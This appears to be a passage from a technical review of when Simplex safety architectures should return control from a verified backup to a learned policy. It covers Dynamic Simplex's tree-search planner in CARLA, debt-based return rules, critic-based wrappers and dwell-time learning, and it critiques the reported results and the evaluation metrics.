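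In a Simplex system, the penalty must not discourage takeovers. Luo and colleagues therefore leave it out of the takeover decision and apply it only when the backup is in control.

### Planning the return in Dynamic Simplex

Dynamic Simplex treats the return as a planning problem. It drives a car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The learned policy steers from camera images, and the backup is CARLA's autopilot, which gets some information, such as the positions of traffic signs, directly from the simulator.

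The module makes a decision whenever something relevant changes: the car enters a new stretch of road, the weather or traffic changes, a sensor fails, or a monitor starts or stops raising an alarm. If the policy is driving, the decision has to be fast. A neural network estimates each controller's average speed and chance of collision under the current conditions, and the module computes

score = α₁ · speed − α₂ · collision risk.

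The backup takes over if it has the higher score. Luo and colleagues trained this network on 164 hours of simulated driving, with varied weather, traffic and camera faults.

If the backup is driving, the module has time to look further ahead. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs:

1. The search starts from the current speed, road, weather, traffic, faults and alarms.
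2. It picks a controller and uses statistical models to draw a random next event, such as rain or a blocked camera.
3. It repeats this until the simulated car has finished the next three stretches of road, adding up the scores and giving later ones less weight.
4. It runs 500 such simulations, concentrating on the choices that have scored well so far, and then keeps the backup or returns control.

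Each score in the search also includes a penalty equal to α₃ times the number of switches so far divided by the largest number possible within the planning period. The first switch adds no penalty. A return that soon leads to another takeover therefore scores worse than one that lasts. The researchers set α₁ and α₂ to 1 and α₃ to 0.5 after manual tuning. If conditions change during a search, the module restarts it.

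α₃ corresponds to *c* in the glare model, and the simulated futures replace the exponential distribution. The planner can therefore wait longer in a storm than in a passing shower, which a fixed interval does not allow.

### What the planner achieved

Luo and colleagues compared the planner with a one-step rule, which uses the fast score in both directions and has no switching penalty. They drove each of four tracks 30 times under three conditions. Each cell gives the result for the one-step rule first and the planner second:

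| Average returns per run | No faults | Camera blocked permanently | Camera blocked at times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downtown | 4.5 / 2.4 | 4.6 / 3.8 | 4.1 / 4.5 |
| Suburb | 1.5 / 0.7 | 1.4 / 2.2 | 1.5 / 1.8 |
| Freeway | 4.7 / 3.0 | 5.5 / 4.2 | 4.0 / 4.2 |
| Tunnel and city | 2.4 / 1.5 | 2.9 / 3.2 | 2.2 / 3.3 |
| Runs not completed, out of 120 | 3 / 1 | 33 / 6 | 21 / 3 |

Without faults, the planner made 42% fewer returns. This shortened the median run on two tracks (freeway from 427 to 362 s, tunnel from 117 to 106 s) and lengthened it on the other two (downtown from 129 to 152 s, suburban from 108 to 111 s).

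The benefit of returning control is clearest on the freeway. The backup alone took 607 s and the policy alone took 291 s. A one-way switch took 565 s, so it kept only 13% of the policy's time advantage. The one-step rule kept 57% and the planner kept 77%.

The results were different with camera faults. The planner returned control more often than the one-step rule on two tracks when the camera was permanently blocked, and on all four when it was intermittently blocked. It still completed far more runs. Part of the difference in returns may be due to crashes, which end a run and any further chance to return control, because the one-step rule crashed much more often. But crashes cannot explain the difference on the tunnel track, where both rules completed every run and the planner still returned control more often under both kinds of fault. The planner's advantage with faults therefore seems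 to come from choosing better moments to return control rather than from switching less.

On the suburban track, the backup was the weaker controller. The autopilot did not complete the track in any of its 30 runs, and neither did the one-way switch. The policy alone failed once without faults and five times with a permanently blocked camera. With the camera blocked, the one-step rule failed 15 times and the planner six. Returning control to the policy more often was probably safer there, which is the reverse of the assumption behind a Simplex system.

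These results have two weaknesses. For each of the five controllers, the printed median times for the tunnel track are identical to a hundredth of a second in all three conditions. The numbers of failures and returns differ, so the times with faults are probably a copying error. The one-step rule is a weak baseline because it has neither a hysteresis band nor a timer, so the experiment doesn't show whether tree search does better than a well-chosen fixed wait.

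### Search time and penalty weights

The length of the search is a trade-off of its own. Luo and colleagues varied the number of simulations per decision on a desktop computer with a 16-core processor and four graphics cards:

| Simulations per decision | Computing time | Travel time | Infraction score (1 is best) | Switches per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 s | 234.68 s | 0.95 | 6.25 |
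| 500 | 0.94 s | 196.84 s | 1 | 5.42 |
| 1,000 | 1.64 s | 232.43 s | 1 | 5.00 |
| 2,000 | 3.00 s | 230.58 s | 1 | 3.33 |

All figures are averages. The infraction score combines the share of the route completed with whether the car hit another vehicle or an object.

Longer searches reduced switching, which may be due to better planning. New events may also interrupt a three-second search more often than a shorter one, leaving the backup in charge by default. A car travelling at 15 m/s covers 45 m in three seconds, so conditions also change somewhat during the search.

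Luo and colleagues recommend 500 simulations because that setting gave the shortest travel time, but the evidence is weak. Travel times for the other three settings were between 230 and 235 s, and nothing in the method explains why 500 should be so much faster than both 100 and 1,000. The paper doesn't state the number of runs, but the averages in the last column are all consistent with 12 per setting. With so few runs, random weather and traffic could account for the gap.

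They also tried 25 combinations of weights, always with α₂ = 1. Raising α₃ from 0 to 1 gradually reduced the number of switches. With α₁ = 1 and no switching penalty, the car was fastest but had more collisions or unfinished runs. It was much slower with α₁ = 0 and α₃ = 1, which gave speed no weight and heavily penalized switching. The best setting lay between these extremes, as in the glare model, but the published chart has no numerical scale, so readers can't judge how sharp the optimum is.

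### No proof of safety

Luo and colleagues say that their approach is not verifiable. Given enough time, the search converges to the best choice for the model it uses, but nothing guarantees that the model is right. Their approach allows a proven takeover test, but in their experiments the takeover decision also relied on a trained network.

The weighted sum also creates a safety problem, because enough extra speed can outweigh a higher chance of collision. This is tolerable in a return rule if a proven takeover test stays active as a safeguard. If the takeover rule uses the same sum, the module may leave the riskier controller in charge even when it has estimated the higher risk.

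The tests also favoured the planner. Its models of weather and traffic used the same random distributions as the simulator, so it had the true odds of each change. On a real road, the designer would have to estimate those odds, and errors in the estimates would affect the planner's decisions.

### Repaying a mistake before the return

A different approach limits the number of handovers without predicting the future. *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (Shahna, Kim and Mattila, 2026) describes a robot that has to reach a goal. A function *V* of the state measures how much of the task remains and is zero at the goal. After each of the policy's actions, the module checks whether *V* has fallen enough. If it hasn't, the backup takes over.

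By the time the backup takes over, the bad action has happened and may have raised *V*. Shahna and colleagues call this increase a debt and assume that it never exceeds a known bound, Δ. The policy gets control back only after the backup has acted for a minimum time and lowered *V* by at least δ from its value at the takeover, where δ is larger than Δ. The state must also lie in a region that suits the policy.

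The number of takeovers then has a limit. Between one takeover and the next, the backup lowers *V* by at least δ, the policy's accepted actions lower it further, and the next rejected action raises it by at most Δ. Each takeover therefore starts at least δ − Δ lower than the last. Since *V* cannot fall below zero, there can be at most

1 + *V*_max/(δ − Δ)

takeovers, rounded down. If *V* is at most 100 and Δ is 3, a required repayment of 5 allows up to 51 takeovers and a repayment of 8 only 21. The larger repayment keeps the backup in charge for longer each time, so the designer faces the same trade-off as with a timer, but measured in progress instead of seconds.

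In 20 simulated runs, the robot made 320 returns with this rule and 796 without it. The repayment test would have rejected 742 of the 796. The robot reached the goal in all 20 runs with the rule and in 18 without it. The other two runs ended because the module found no permitted way to continue, not because of a collision.

These runs show that the rule prevents many pointless returns, but not that it improves performance on the task. The policy alone and the backup alone also reached the goal in all 20 runs, so the robot didn't need both controllers. Shahna and colleagues also tested a 6,000 kg robot on asphalt and soft ground. The backup took control eight times in 24 trials, and the policy regained control each time. They had not verified the conditions of their proof for either the simulated or the real robot.

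The method needs a backup controller that makes progress towards the goal. A backup that only brakes a rover can never make up a shortfall in progress, and one that moves a drone away from a wall may increase it.

### Letting the system learn when to return

Most return rules still use values fixed in advance, such as the waiting time on Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot. Several papers from 2026 set the rule from data instead.

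*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) uses the policy's own critic, a network trained alongside it to estimate future reward from each state. The module stores a critic value, starting with that of the initial state. If the current estimate beats the stored value by a set amount ν, the policy acts and the current estimate becomes the new stored value. If not, the policy still acts with probability *p*λ^*t*, which shrinks at every step *t* because λ is less than 1, and otherwise the backup acts.

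They prove that the combination reaches the goal with at least the same guaranteed probability as the backup alone. The module caps the critic's estimate, so the policy can beat the record by ν only a limited number of times. The random draws allow at most *p*/(1 − λ) further steps on average, or 50 steps with *p* = 0.5 and λ = 0.99. The backup therefore eventually keeps control and completes the task.

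This approach suits a task with an end better than an endless patrol, and it requires a backup that can complete the task. Malaniya and colleagues point out that the guarantee covers reaching the goal but not avoiding obstacles on the way. A Simplex system would therefore still need its takeover test. The critic's estimates may also be too optimistic in the unfamiliar conditions that caused the takeover.

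*Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) compares controllers by the total penalty each would have incurred. The software uses the machine's actual motion to work out the effect of disturbances such as wind. It then simulates every candidate controller under the same disturbances and adds up each one's penalties. Controllers with lower totals are more likely to be selected, but the others keep some chance in case conditions change.

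Simulating the policy would remove one weakness of shadow mode, in which the policy reacts only to states that the backup produces. In the simulation, the policy follows its own path, so a drone policy that would fly into the wall does so there and is penalized. The method needs a model accurate enough to reproduce that path. The method's random selections would also have to pass the takeover test.

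*Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (Chekan, Etesami and Langbort, 2026) presents an algorithm that learns the minimum dwell time, which is the shortest safe stay in each mode. The usual formula for this time requires the machine's dynamics, which the paper assumes are unknown. The algorithm estimates them from noisy measurements while the machine runs, then uses the estimate to derive both the controllers and the dwell times. An outside agent chooses the order of the modes, so the algorithm controls only the timing of each switch.

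The analysis compares the algorithm's cost with that of a benchmark that knows the dynamics from the start. The extra cost grows roughly as the number of switches to the power ¾, plus a term for "malignant" switches, which tend to increase the cost of later switches. Without that term, 16 times as many switches cause only eight times the extra cost, because the algorithm keeps learning. The theory covers linear systems with linear controllers, so a neural policy would need a different analysis.

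### What an evaluation should report

Published tests of return rules are hard to compare because each reports different quantities. Five measures would cover most of what a designer needs:

- **Share of time under the policy.** This measure needs the others beside it, because a high share can accompany bad behaviour. Kloos and Majumdar's new controller had 75.4% of the time under the return rule that made the system diverge, and only 6.3% under the stable one.
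- **Returns per hour.** Counts per run mix up the switching rate with the length of the run. On the freeway, the planner made 36% fewer returns per run than the one-step rule, but its runs were also shorter. Dividing by the median times gives about 30 returns an hour instead of 40, a reduction of only 25%.
- **Time from each return to the next takeover.** This is the most direct test of a return rule, and neither Luo and colleagues nor Shahna and colleagues report it. The distribution matters more than the average, since a few long runs can hide many returns that fail within seconds. If a mission ends before another takeover, the log should record the time as a minimum.
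- **Mission time.** This should include missions that never finished. An average over successful runs alone flatters a rule that fails on the difficult ones.
- **Violations.** The report should say which controller was in charge and how long ago control had changed hands. It should also give the distance or time covered. Desai and colleagues' drone flew about 1,500 km in simulation, which works out at one takeover every 14 km and one crash every 44 km.

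A small number of runs without faults can't rule out a low failure rate. The planner completed all 30 freeway runs without faults, but a rule that fails in 10% of runs would also do so about 4% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 runs without a failure.

The comparison should include the policy alone, the backup alone, a one-way switch and a fixed timer, all with the same starting conditions and disturbances. The first two are needed to tell whether the task required both controllers. The timer is easy to add, and a planner that performs no better than the timer is not worth its computing time.
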